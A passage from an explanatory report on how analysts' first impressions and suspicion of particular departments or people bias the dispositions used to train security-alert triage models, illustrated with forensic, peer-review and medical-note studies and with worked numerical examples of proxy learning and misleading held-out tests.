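Later research has not settled the matter. *Cognitive bias research in forensic science* (Cooper and Meterko, 2019) reviewed 29 studies from 14 forensic fields for the Innocence Project, an American organisation that works to overturn wrongful convictions. It found evidence that case details, how examiners receive samples for comparison, and knowledge of an earlier verdict can influence conclusions. Curley and colleagues point out that many of these studies had small samples or faulty statistics. *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material* (Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues, 2024) gave fingerprint experts and students different amounts of case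 information and found that withholding it made no difference.

Ambiguity may explain some of the disagreement. In earlier laboratory work by Dror's group, emotional stories made students more likely to see a match between unclear fingerprints but had little effect when the answer was obvious. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) lists ambiguity and expertise among the main factors that determine whether context biases a decision.

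Curley and colleagues also argue that seemingly irrelevant context does not always cause errors. A suspect's confession is evidence of guilt, so an examiner who considers it may be right more often. Their review cites Thompson's reply that weighing such evidence is the jury's job. If a jury hears both a confession and a fingerprint match that the confession influenced, it will count the confession twice. Similarly, if analysts escalate an alert partly because of its severity score, a model trained on their labels will overestimate how strongly the score indicates theft.

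#### Following a colleague or a computer

Fingerprint examiners can also be influenced by each other's verdicts. *Cognitive and contextual influences in determination of latent fingerprint suitability* found that examiners were more likely to call a print unsuitable for comparison if they knew that a colleague had already done so. Knowing that a colleague had called it suitable had no such effect. The influence of an "unsuitable" verdict was weaker among certified examiners, but it did not disappear. Perhaps that verdict was easier to follow because it meant less work, in which case analysts might copy dismissals more readily than escalations.

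Computers can have a similar influence. Police software searches large databases for prints that resemble one from a crime scene and lists the closest candidates in order. *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Wertheim, Fraser-MacKenzie and Walajtys, 2012) describes a study in which 23 examiners worked through 3,680 such lists, making 55,200 comparisons. According to Curley and colleagues, examiners were much more likely to wrongly declare a match when the print was near the top of the list than when it was near the bottom.

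### When people check a model's suggestions

Many organisations save time by having a model suggest labels for people to check. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this arrangement in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 US residents on the crowdwork platform Prolific. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports. Each table had a figure above it for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and the participant had to mark the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and already had the right answers from experts.

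Beck and colleagues randomly varied three conditions. Half of the participants had to type in the right figure when they rejected one. Each participant's first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%. The researchers measured performance on the remaining seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

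Participants who had to type corrections caught fewer errors, probably because accepting a figure was less work. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66%. Analysts reviewing an alert queue would probably accept more of a model's mistakes if they could agree with one click but had to write a justification to overrule it. If the model usually errs by escalating harmless alerts, most of those mistakes would affect innocent employees.

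Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance. About 44% of the participants had answered questions about AI a week earlier. Among them, sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, but sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, such as being more careful in general. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like the enthusiasts.

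The bonus made no clear difference, and participants whose first three suggested figures were wrong were not noticeably more wary afterwards. This second result is about people's first impression of the AI, so it doesn't show that first impressions of each case are weak. On every table, the suggested figure was the first impression, but the experiment had no group without suggestions, so it could not measure how strongly they influenced people.

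Some errors were much easier to catch than others. Participants caught 82% of errors involving a miscopied figure and about 77% of those involving a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the task's definitions to recognise. Similarly, an analyst might easily notice that a model had miscounted the copied files, but not that it had misjudged why an employee copied them.

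#### How a suggestion becomes the next training label

Suppose the company trains a model on its analysts' old dispositions, and the model suggests "escalate" for an unclear alert from the distrusted department. The analyst sees this suggestion first, finds a few details that fit it, and agrees. The company then adds the analyst's disposition to the next model's training data, where it looks like an independent human judgement even though the old model helped to produce it.

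Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which labellers who checked suggestions made more systematic errors than labellers who worked unaided, whose errors were more random. Suggestions can therefore replace label noise with label bias. They also warn that if all the labellers saw the same suggestions, their agreement may make the labels look better than they are. A held-out test set labelled this way would have the same flaw.

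A simple calculation shows when this cycle would make matters worse. Let q be the share of harmless alerts that the model wrongly suggests escalating. Analysts accept a share a of these wrong suggestions, and they wrongly overrule a share b of the correct suggestions to dismiss. The share of harmless alerts that end up with the wrong label is:

q′ = a × q + b × (1 − q)

If the next model exactly reproduces the errors in its labels, q′ becomes the new q. Suppose the first model wrongly suggests escalating 10% of harmless alerts in every department, and analysts always overrule 5% of correct dismissals. They accept 40% of wrong suggestions to escalate for most departments, but 80% for the distrusted one. After three rounds of retraining, the error rate is about 8% for most departments and 16% for the distrusted one. The rates eventually settle at about 8% and 20%.

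If the analysts instead accepted 40% of wrong suggestions in every department, any initial gap in the first model would shrink by about two thirds each round. Human checking can therefore correct a model's bias if the checkers don't share it, but it can also create bias in a model that had none. These figures are only illustrative, because real models don't copy their labels' errors exactly.

### Would trained analysts do the same?

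Beck and colleagues caution that experts may differ from crowd workers in motivation and bias. Crowd workers earn little for each item and rarely have to explain an answer, whereas an analyst may have to defend a decision to a manager. The drop in accuracy from 79% to 63% that Eickhoff reported is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy analysts would lose. But analysts have colleagues to agree with and opinions about the people they judge, which could strengthen some biases.

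Expertise may protect people only within a narrow field. In the study by Pena and colleagues, fingerprint experts were better than students at comparing fingerprints but no better at comparing shoe marks. A security analyst who knows a lot about file transfers may be no better than anyone else at judging an employee's motives.

Experts are also poor at noticing their own bias. In *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2017) surveyed 403 forensic examiners in 21 countries. Most considered bias a problem in forensic science, but few thought it affected their own judgements. Warning analysts about bias may therefore achieve less than controlling the order in which they see the facts of a case.

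Digital forensics examiners, who search computers and phones for evidence, are probably the group most similar to security analysts. Bastian's *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability* reports on a 2021 study by Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror, which found that background information about a case could bias what examiners observed in the evidence. The examiners' findings were also often inconsistent with one another, so some of the differences between analysts' labels may be unrelated to first impressions.

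## How does suspicion of a person or department get into the labels?

An analyst's first impression of an alert can come from organisational bias as well as from the alert itself. This bias can influence which alerts analysts examine, how much evidence they want before escalating one, and how they categorise what they find. Misplaced trust does as much damage as misplaced suspicion, because it leaves real breaches labelled as harmless.

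Many organisations run insider-threat programmes, which look for employees who steal or leak from their employer. *Strategies for Addressing Bias in Insider Threat Programs* (2022) is a guide for the people who run them, written by a committee of the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an American trade association. It covers availability, confirmation and anchoring bias, as well as authority bias, the habit of treating a senior person's opinion as fact. If a senior leader questions a finding, for example, investigators may conclude that the case is weak. Suspicion can also cover a whole group. From the 1940s until 1995, the US government treated homosexuality as a security risk, although nobody ever found a link between sexual orientation and espionage.

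INSA identifies labelling as one of the points where these biases enter and warns that models trained on the labels may reproduce them. The paper is professional guidance and contains no measurements, so its examples are plausible but don't show how often biased labels occur or how biased they are.

### Who gets examined

Suppose that one in ten alerts is a real breach in both the sales and finance departments. The company can do 100 thorough reviews a month, and the reviews are always correct. Past reviews found 12 breaches in sales and 8 in finance.

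That gap means very little. If both departments had received equal scrutiny, luck alone would split 20 finds 12 to 8, or more unevenly, about half the time. But a manager who allocates the next 100 reviews in proportion to past finds will send 60 to sales and 40 to finance. On average, these will uncover six breaches in sales and four in finance, bringing the totals to 18 and 12. The split is still 60 to 40, so the manager will divide the following month's reviews the same way.

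The table compares this rule with two others after ten months, using average results.

| How the manager shares out 100 reviews a month | Total finds in sales | Total finds in finance |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 62 | 58 |
| In proportion to past finds | 72 | 48 |
| All to the department with more past finds | 112 | 8 |

Sending every review to the department with the highest total makes the imbalance permanent. Nobody reviews finance again, so its total stays at eight however many breaches occur there.

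Sharing reviews in proportion is less extreme, but the split still shifts by chance and nothing moves it back towards equality. If the manager adjusted the shares after every find, sales would eventually settle at between about 38% and 80% of the reviews in 95% of cases. Finance would have an 18% chance of ending up with the larger share, purely through luck.

The rule is also slow to correct a mistake. Suppose finance is actually the worse department, with breaches in 12% of its alerts compared with 10% in sales. Finance would still not overtake sales in recorded breaches until the twentieth month.

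The manager mistakenly compares the number of finds without dividing by the number of reviews. Six finds in 60 reviews and four in 40 are both rates of 10%. The company could see this if it kept a record of every review and reviewers chose alerts the same way in both departments.

Training data can hide the problem again. Suppose each department produces 500 alerts a month, of which 50 are breaches, and the company labels every alert "harmless" unless a review found a breach. Under the proportional rule, 1.2% of sales alerts and 0.8% of finance alerts are labelled "breach". A model trained on these labels could learn that sales is 50% riskier than finance, although both departments have the same breach rate.

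The company could avoid this by leaving out unreviewed alerts, but only if it knows which ones they are. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on sorting alerts, distinguishes the true answer, the analyst's answer, and cases where nobody gave an answer. It also describes how overloaded analysts suppress whole types of alert with blanket rules or skim the queue by severity. If the software then files every unopened alert as "dismissed", the labels will show that an analyst cleared alerts that nobody reviewed.

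### The FBI and the wrong spy

During the 1990s, the FBI was looking for a spy who had betrayed American secrets to Moscow, and it spent years investigating the CIA officer Brian Kelley. The spy was Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, whom the bureau arrested in February 2001. *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), by the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, examines what went wrong and refers to Kelley only as a CIA suspect. Kelley told his own story in CBS News' *To Catch A Spy*.

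The FBI had rarely scrutinised its own staff. In 1986 it learned that the Soviet authorities had arrested its two most important sources in the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. A task force tried to find out who had betrayed them, but document controls were so poor that it could not tell which FBI employees had known about the two men. It therefore investigated none of them, and then reported no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. In 1993, a joint FBI and CIA team listed 40 CIA employees who had access to the compromised operations, but made no comparable list for the FBI. Throughout the search for the spy who turned out to be Hanssen, the FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees.

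Kelley passed a lie-detector test. An FBI agent posing as a Russian officer then visited him at home and offered to help him flee the country, and Kelley reported the visit the next morning. According to his lawyer, John Moustakas, the investigators took the test result and the report as proof of how good a spy he was. INSA repeats this account as fact. David Szady, who ran the investigation, told CBS News that the leads had pointed to the CIA and that it was an insult to say the FBI was unwilling to look at itself.

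The FBI had some grounds for its suspicion. Two CIA officers, Aldrich Ames and Harold Nicholson, had recently turned out to be Russian spies, and the Inspector General called the initial choice of suspect "understandable". The bureau also knew that its own agents could commit treason, since it had arrested one of them, Earl Pitts, in 1996. But the Inspector General concluded that the squad became so committed to its theory that it lost some of its objectivity, partly because the agents believed that an objective and scientific process had identified their suspect. A security team could easily believe the same about a name at the top of a model's list.

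CBS News reported that eight of roughly 25 investigators believed Kelley, and several senior FBI managers had serious doubts about his guilt. The FBI still sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented his guilt as beyond doubt. A label taken from that report would have been "spy", with no record of the disagreement.

By contrast, the personnel and security files of Hanssen, the most damaging spy in the FBI's history, omitted two incidents. He broke into colleagues' computers and escaped blame by claiming to be exposing a security flaw. Later he tried to install password-breaking software on his FBI computer, and said he wanted to connect a colour printer. The FBI never gave him a lie-detector test in 25 years, because its security programme relied on trusting its staff. Training data built from those files would have included a clean record for him.

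This failure shows that suspicion of one group and trust in another can produce both kinds of labelling error in a single investigation. But it is one famous case, and hindsight makes the missed clues look more obvious than they were.

### How much evidence is enough

Even if analysts examine every department equally, they may judge the evidence by different standards. Suppose each department has 100 alerts, including ten real thefts. Among the harmless alerts, 30% have at least one suspicious detail and 10% have at least two. Among the thefts, the figures are 90% and 60%. Analysts escalate an alert from the distrusted department if they find one suspicious detail, but require two for a trusted department.

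| | Distrusted department | Trusted department |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless alerts labelled "escalate" | 27 | 9 |
| Thefts labelled "escalate" | 9 | 6 |
| Thefts labelled "dismiss" | 1 | 4 |
| Total labelled "escalate" | 36 | 15 |

Employees in the two departments behaved identically, but the distrusted department now looks 2.4 times as bad. Its innocent employees receive most of the false accusations, and thieves in the trusted department are four times as likely to escape.

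Requiring less evidence against a department with a worse record would be fair if the record were sound, but the record may come from uneven scrutiny, as it did for sales, or from years of applying this same lower standard.

Trust in a particular person can also raise the standard. INSA warns that analysts may play down a threat from a friend, and that managers may overlook a team member's violation to avoid embarrassment. Investigators may also give a high-ranking employee the benefit of the doubt, out of respect or out of fear for their own careers. If analysts regularly dismiss alerts about senior staff for these reasons, seniority will predict "dismiss" in the training data. INSA recommends masking identities until someone has made an initial decision to assess an alert.

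#### One paper, two authors

Academic peer review offers a good measure of what reputation alone can do. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a real finance paper by two of its co-authors: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. The main comparison covers 313 reviewers who accepted an invitation that named no author, and then received a manuscript that named Smith, Inoua or nobody.

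| Name on the manuscript | Recommended "reject" | Recommended "accept" or "minor revision" |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 26 percentage points compared with the anonymous version, and Inoua's raised it by 17. So favouring the famous author distorted the verdicts at least as much as disfavouring the unknown one. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the information was new and that the data supported the conclusions, although everyone had the same text. If a journal trained a model on such reviews to screen new submissions, the author's name would be a very useful shortcut for predicting the verdicts.

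The experiment used one paper and one pair of authors, and few people have reputations as strong as a Nobel laureate's. The two names may also suggest different origins, and some reviewers may have reacted to that rather than to fame. Being unknown is also different from being distrusted, so the 17 points are only a rough guide to how large an effect suspicion might have.

A department's reputation may have a weaker effect than a famous person's. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate research abstracts attributed to high-status or lower-status countries and universities. They found only weak evidence that country or university status affected the ratings. A university is probably a closer match for a department than Vernon Smith is. However, the scientists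 were rating strangers' work in a survey, whereas analysts hear complaints about the sales team from colleagues they know.

### Suspicion in the case notes

An analyst can also pick up suspicion from a colleague's notes alone. Medical records are the best-studied example. In *Do Words Matter?*, Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues (2018) gave each of 413 medical students and trainee doctors one of two notes about an invented patient with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. Both notes gave the same medical facts, but one used stigmatising language.

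Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter* (2018) prints some of the paired wordings. In the neutral note, the patient has about eight to ten pain crises a year and typically needs opioids for them. In the stigmatising note, he is "narcotic dependent and in our ED [emergency department] frequently". He is "in obvious distress" in the neutral note but only "appears to be in distress" in the stigmatising one.

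Readers of the stigmatising note had more negative attitudes towards the patient than readers of the neutral note, averaging 20.6 compared with 25.6 on a scale from 7 to 35. The trainee doctors also chose less intensive pain treatment (5.56 compared with 6.22 on a scale from 2 to 7). Recognising the language as stigmatising did not prevent the effect.

A security file could work the same way. "He claims his manager asked for the files" and "His manager asked for the files, he says" report the same statement, but the first makes it sound like a lie. If the next analyst escalates partly because of that wording, the company will have two suspicious dispositions that both stem from one person's opinion.

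Software that drafts the notes may not help, because people edit the drafts. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared 66,297 sections of AI-drafted medical notes with the clinicians' final versions. Stigmatising terms appeared in 21.4% of the draft sections and 24.0% of the final ones, and clinicians added such terms more often than they removed them. The study detected the terms with a word list, which can't always tell judgemental uses from ordinary clinical ones, so the difference between drafts and final notes is more informative than either percentage.

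Language models respond to this wording as well. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models invented cases involving sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. The researchers rewrote between one and 21 passages of each case to doubt, blame or insult the patient, but kept test results and vital signs the same. All nine models tended to recommend less intensive care when given the rewritten notes. A single sentence could shift the recommendations, and more sentences shifted them further. Language that cast doubt on the patient's symptoms had the largest effect on recommended treatment.

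The wording of the notes mattered much more than the patient's stated race, gender or age. A security model tested only by swapping names or departments might therefore pass and still treat an employee harshly because of an earlier analyst's choice of words. Having the models reason for longer reduced the problem only partly, and asking them to rewrite the notes neutrally before deciding worked less well.

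Some of the paired sentences differ in substance as well as tone. In one pair, the patient "sometimes" needs more oxycodone than prescribed in the neutral version, but "frequently" overuses it in the stigmatising version. A model that reacts to that difference is partly reacting to a change in the reported facts. The study also scored more comprehensive care as better, which will not be right for every patient. Even so, security notes probably contain the same mixture of fact and judgement, and a model cannot reliably separate them.

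### Which answers the form allows

Analysts can only record what the software allows. INSA gives the example of someone filing sexual harassment as a "personality conflict" rather than as criminal behaviour. It also points out that an organisation may have no suitable label for incidents related to mental health. In either case, the recorded category will misdescribe what happened.

A person's or department's reputation can influence a label more when the form has no option for "not yet known". Suppose the company's form offers only "dismiss" and "escalate", and an analyst cannot tell whether a transfer was authorised. The analyst has to choose, and may escalate the alert if it concerns the distrusted department but dismiss it if it concerns a director. Either label then looks like a finding, even though the analyst did not know the answer.

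An extra category helps only if the training labels keep it. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of several thousand real investigations, along with an alert-handling system built from several cooperating AI agents. The dataset's labels include "undetermined", for alerts with insufficient evidence, but this is a subtype of "non-actionable", alongside expected behaviour and false alarms. Training a model only on the division between actionable and non-actionable alerts would therefore teach it that a lack of evidence means there was nothing to act on.

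Labelling alerts as safe when they were closed for lack of evidence would favour the people who are hardest to investigate. If analysts hesitate to request a director's emails, they will close more of the director's alerts for lack of evidence, and the model will learn from each one to treat directors as safe. Removing undetermined cases from the training data would not fully solve the problem, because the remaining cases would include fewer of the awkward ones about senior staff.

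### Security tools that learn from dispositions

Companies usually handle alerts in a security operations centre, a team that watches for outside attacks and employee misconduct. Several recent tools for these teams are trained on the analysts' past decisions or evaluated against them.

In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) used dispositions from a large company's centre to improve an AI agent that sorts alerts. The agent follows written instructions, which the researchers call a skill. A language model compares the agent's decisions with the analysts', works out why they differ, and rewrites the instructions. The researchers acknowledge that the labels reflect one company's priorities and tolerance for risk "rather than a universal ground truth".

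Their method requires that, for each of four types of alert, the final instructions lead the agent to escalate every alert that the analysts escalated in a sample of 100. This is sensible because a missed attack can do far more harm than an unnecessary review, but if the analysts escalated a harmless alert because they distrusted someone, the agent has to escalate it too. The method then tries to make the agent close as many of the alerts the analysts dismissed as possible, so their mistaken dismissals also influence the instructions.

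For three of the four alert types, the agent escalated every later alert that the analysts had escalated. For the fourth, it escalated 80.7% of them. This test measures only agreement with the analysts, as does any held-out test that uses labels from the same people.

Chen and colleagues also present the method as a way to merge analysts' differing standards into one for the organisation. Like a majority vote, that could remove the effect of one analyst's grudge, but it could also turn a suspicion that most of them share into official policy. The instructions are ordinary text, so a supervisor could spot a rule that openly targets a department, although a rule about late-evening logins, for example, might target it less visibly. The design also includes checks on a sample of the alerts the agent closes, which gives people a chance to find breaches where they had stopped looking.

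Past verdicts may influence a model's inputs as well as its labels. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, tested several ways of ranking alerts, using 74,909 alerts with analysts' verdicts. One input was the category that the monitoring software had given each alert. Ranking by this category alone placed an alert that analysts had called a threat above one they had called benign 99.5% of the time, counting ties as half.

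The software may be very good, or analysts may have followed the category on their screens, as Eickhoff's crowd workers followed earlier votes. Ghifiardi and Rachman raise another possibility, that whoever updated the software's rules used analysts' past verdicts as a guide. If so, the category may carry the institution's old biases into new decisions. They recommend auditing such a system before anyone relies on it, to check whether the categories vary with the analyst, the shift or the age of the rule. For a company worried about organisational bias, the audit should also check whether the categories vary with the department of the employee concerned.

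The data often contain enough information for a model to learn such a bias. The records in *CORTEX* include usernames, cities, countries and internet providers. Wei and colleagues replaced sensitive details such as usernames with pseudonyms, which protects privacy. But if the same employee always has the same pseudonym, a model can still learn that analysts usually escalate that employee's alerts.

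How strongly department-level bias affects labels like these is still an open question. It can't be measured from the datasets alone, because they contain no independent record of what each employee did. If analysts escalated 30% of the alerts from one department and 10% of those from another, the gap could come from real misconduct, prejudice or both. To separate these causes, a company would need people who did not know the original decisions to review a random sample of alerts from each department, including alerts that analysts had dismissed or never opened.

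## Why would a model learn who someone is instead of what they did?

An invented example can show how much harm a biased model does because, unlike real dispositions, it comes with the right answers.

Suppose departments A and B each produce 10,000 alerts, of which 10% are clear breaches, 70% are clearly harmless, and 20% are ambiguous, such as a large transfer late in the evening with no record of permission. In both departments, one in five ambiguous alerts is really a breach. The analysts label every clear alert correctly, but they distrust A, so they mark 60% of its ambiguous alerts as breaches, compared with 20% of B's.

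| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear breaches | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clearly harmless alerts | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Ambiguous alerts | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Ambiguous alerts that are really breaches | 400 | 400 |
| Ambiguous alerts labelled "breach" | 1,200 | 400 |

The odds that an ambiguous alert is labelled "breach" are 60 to 40, or 1.5, in department A and 20 to 80, or 0.25, in department B. The odds are six times as high in A, although employees in the two departments behaved identically.

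### Why the best fit uses the department

Let X be the behaviour recorded in an alert, D the department, Y the true target and L the label. In this example, the department adds nothing to what the behaviour reveals about the truth:

P(Y = breach | X, D) = P(Y = breach | X)

An analyst who reads an alert forms some degree of suspicion, S, and marks a breach if S is above a certain bar. S can depend on details missing from the data, so two alerts that look the same to a model may arouse different suspicion. If each department has its own bar, t_D, then:

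P(L = breach | X, D) = P(S > t_D | X)

When department A's bar is lower than B's, some alerts are suspicious enough to clear A's bar but not B's. Analysts mark these as breaches in A but not in B, so the department helps predict the label but not whether a breach occurred.

Training rewards a model for matching the labels. By the usual measures of error, the best estimate for a set of similar alerts is the share of them labelled "breach", which is 60% for A's ambiguous alerts and 20% for B's. If a model cannot tell the departments apart, its best estimate is 40% for both.

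A model that has access to the department will fit the labels better by using it. If a share p of some alerts has the label "breach" and the model estimates exactly p, its average squared error is p × (1 − p). With the department, this is 0.24 for A's ambiguous alerts and 0.16 for B's, for an average of 0.20, compared with 0.24 without it. More data labelled in the same way will not remove the advantage of using the department.

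Real models do not always find the best fit. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, that had learned to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. It identified ten superficial patterns that predicted the labels, then edited them out of the text to see whether the models' answers changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pairing of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though it raised the odds of the label "contradiction" tenfold. So a sixfold difference in odds makes the department useful for predicting the label, but doesn't prove that a particular model uses it.

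Still, a department field is easy to learn from. Reading one field is much easier than working out from a string of file transfers whether someone had permission. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the standard training method for neural networks favours simple rules, and that a common measure of error does little to drive further learning once a network has found a simple predictor.

### The held-out test picks the worse model

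Suppose the company trains one model on behaviour and department, and another on behaviour alone. Each flags an alert as a breach if it estimates the chance of a "breach" label at more than 50%. Both classify the clear alerts correctly. For the ambiguous alerts, the first model estimates 60% for A's and 20% for B's, so it flags all of A's and none of B's. The behaviour-only model estimates 40% for every ambiguous alert and flags none.

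| | Sees the department | Behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the label: clear alerts | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Matches the label: A's ambiguous alerts | 1,200 | 800 |
| Matches the label: B's ambiguous alerts | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| **Agreement with the labels** | **94%** | **92%** |
| Right answer: clear alerts | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Right answer: A's ambiguous alerts | 400 | 1,600 |
| Right answer: B's ambiguous alerts | 1,600 | 1,600 |
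| **Agreement with the truth** | **90%** | **96%** |

A held-out test measures only agreement with the labels, so the company would choose the model that is given the department. That model makes 2,000 mistakes, flagging 1,600 innocent employees in A and missing 400 real breaches in B, while the other makes 800. Testing on next month's alerts would give the same result if the same analysts labelled them.

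The two models disagree only about A's 2,000 ambiguous alerts. One in five of these is a real breach, so flagging all of them would be wrong more often than right.

The company may not care most about accuracy, though. The behaviour-only model misses 800 breaches, twice as many as the other model, and a missed breach could cost far more than a needless investigation. If a missed breach costs more than four times as much, the company would do better with the model that uses the department than with the behaviour-only model at this cutoff. But it would then do better still to flag every ambiguous alert in both departments. Since the alerts are equally risky, treating the departments differently is never the best policy.

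The company could flag them all by lowering the cutoff to 30%. The behaviour-only model would catch every breach, but its accuracy would fall to 84%. Its 40% estimates are still twice the true rate, because removing the department spreads the analysts' suspicion evenly without making it more accurate.

The harm is less visible if the company uses the models only to order its review queue. Suppose it can review 4,000 alerts. Both models rank the 2,000 clear breaches first. The model that uses department then fills the other 2,000 places with ambiguous alerts from A, while the behaviour-only model fills them from both departments. Reviewing these ambiguous alerts uncovers about 400 breaches either way, so the company would notice no loss. But with the model that uses department, all 400 come from A, so A ends up with about 1,400 recorded breaches and B with 1,000.

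### How this differs from an ordinary shortcut

The idea of a shortcut is older than neural networks. Geirhos and colleagues connect it to unintended cue learning in animal psychology. They describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling similar colours apart, but were in fact smelling the paint. Once the experimenters controlled for smell, the apparent ability disappeared.

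Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes. It did well on held-out pictures that followed the same pattern, but did no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that passes tests on data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically.

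This definition works for stars and moons because the people who label the test pictures recognise a star wherever it appears. It works less well for the distrusted department or the rival's badge on the football forum. Suppose a tester swaps the department names on a new set of alerts and asks the same analysts to label them. Both the analysts and the model will be harsher on the alerts that now carry A's name. Changing the data exposes an ordinary shortcut, but it can miss this one because the labellers use it too.

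For the same reason, a standard check for shortcuts can give the wrong result. Researchers often divide the test data into groups and measure the model's accuracy in the worst group, since a shortcut usually fails on cases that go against the pattern. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that this figure was below 10% for several uncorrected image classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT to detect toxic online comments, and grouped the test comments by their label and by which of eight identities they mentioned. The model was 93% accurate overall but only 59% in the worst group.

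Grouping the running example's alerts by label and department gives four groups. The model that sees the department does worst on B's alerts labelled "breach", flagging 1,000 of 1,400 (71%). The behaviour-only model does worst on A's alerts labelled "breach", flagging 1,000 of 2,200 (45%). The check therefore favours the biased model by 26 percentage points, compared with two in the ordinary held-out test, because the behaviour-only model is marked wrong when it doesn't repeat the analysts' accusations against A.

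### Why deleting the department column is not enough

Even if the company removes the department from the data, other inputs may reveal it. Suppose A's employees tend to start work late, and a late-login pattern appears in 90% of A's ambiguous alerts and 10% of B's. Of the 2,000 ambiguous alerts with this pattern, 1,800 come from A and 200 from B. Analysts labelled 60% of A's and 20% of B's as breaches, or 56% overall. That is above the cutoff, so a model that has the login pattern as an input flags all 2,000. It clears all the ambiguous alerts without the pattern, because analysts labelled only 24% of them as breaches.

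This model agrees with the labels on 93.2% of all alerts and with the truth on 90%. Deleting the column has not improved its accuracy. The model now treats 200 of A's ambiguous alerts more leniently and flags 200 of B's because those employees log in late. With these numbers, any proxy that identifies the department correctly more than 75% of the time can push alerts over the cutoff. Several weaker proxies together may do the same.

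*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment that produced this effect. The researchers trained a neural network to judge whether breast tissue was dense, using mammograms from three manufacturers' scanners. For one manufacturer at a time, they changed the label from "dense" to "not dense" for 30% of patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories. They left the most extreme cases alone because people rarely mislabel those. The network received only the images, but a separate network could identify the manufacturer from an image with no errors in ranking.

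When the false labels affected images from Fujifilm scanners, which made up 2.7% of the total, the network's detection rate for dense tissue on those images fell from 92.3% to 75.0%. For the other two manufacturers it fell by less than one percentage point. The network had apparently learned a different standard for Fujifilm images, although it was not given the manufacturer of any image.

The researchers also divided the images into three random groups, which no network could tell apart, and mislabelled one group in the same way. When they chose the network's cutoff using correct labels, the detection rate fell by less than a percentage point in every group. A model can apply a separate standard to a group only if it can distinguish that group from the others.

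Choosing the cutoff with biased labels caused further damage. Stanley and colleagues set it so that the network would flag 10% of the images labelled "not dense". If some of those images really show dense tissue, flagging them counts as a false alarm, so the cutoff has to rise to keep the rate at 10%. When the false labels affected Hologic scanners, which produced 89% of the images, the detection rate for Hologic was 89.8% with a cutoff based on correct labels and 51.8% with one based on biased labels. The study tested bias linked to scanners rather than people, and the researchers introduced it themselves, but this meant they could compare the network's results with the original labels.

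Text can reveal identity as easily as an image can. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, left out the gender field from 1,112 applications to a master's programme and converted the rest into lists of numbers, as developers commonly do before training a model on text. Given a man's application and a woman's, a simple model could still use the numbers to tell which was which 99.6% of the time. The letters and essays contained names and pronouns, which made this an easy case, but a security analyst's notes would contain them too. Isley and colleagues also derived a formula showing that a model inherits more of the labels' bias the more strongly its inputs reveal the group.

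Amazon's experimental hiring tool is the usual example of a model that found proxies. It learned from past hiring decisions and favoured men. Geirhos and colleagues write that removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the names of women's colleges. But Isley and colleagues warn that biased labels may not be the whole explanation. If the data didn't record some job-relevant quality that was more common in one sex, a model could use gender as a proxy for it even if the labels were fair.

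A model whose inputs reveal a person's group does not necessarily rely on it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) tested how well a sensitive attribute could be read from the internals of image classifiers. The attribute was almost as readable in classifiers trained on balanced data as in those trained on skewed data, even though the balanced ones were much more accurate for the worst-off group. If the company finds that the department is recoverable, it should be suspicious of the model, but the finding is weak evidence that the model relies on the department.

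### When more information makes a model worse

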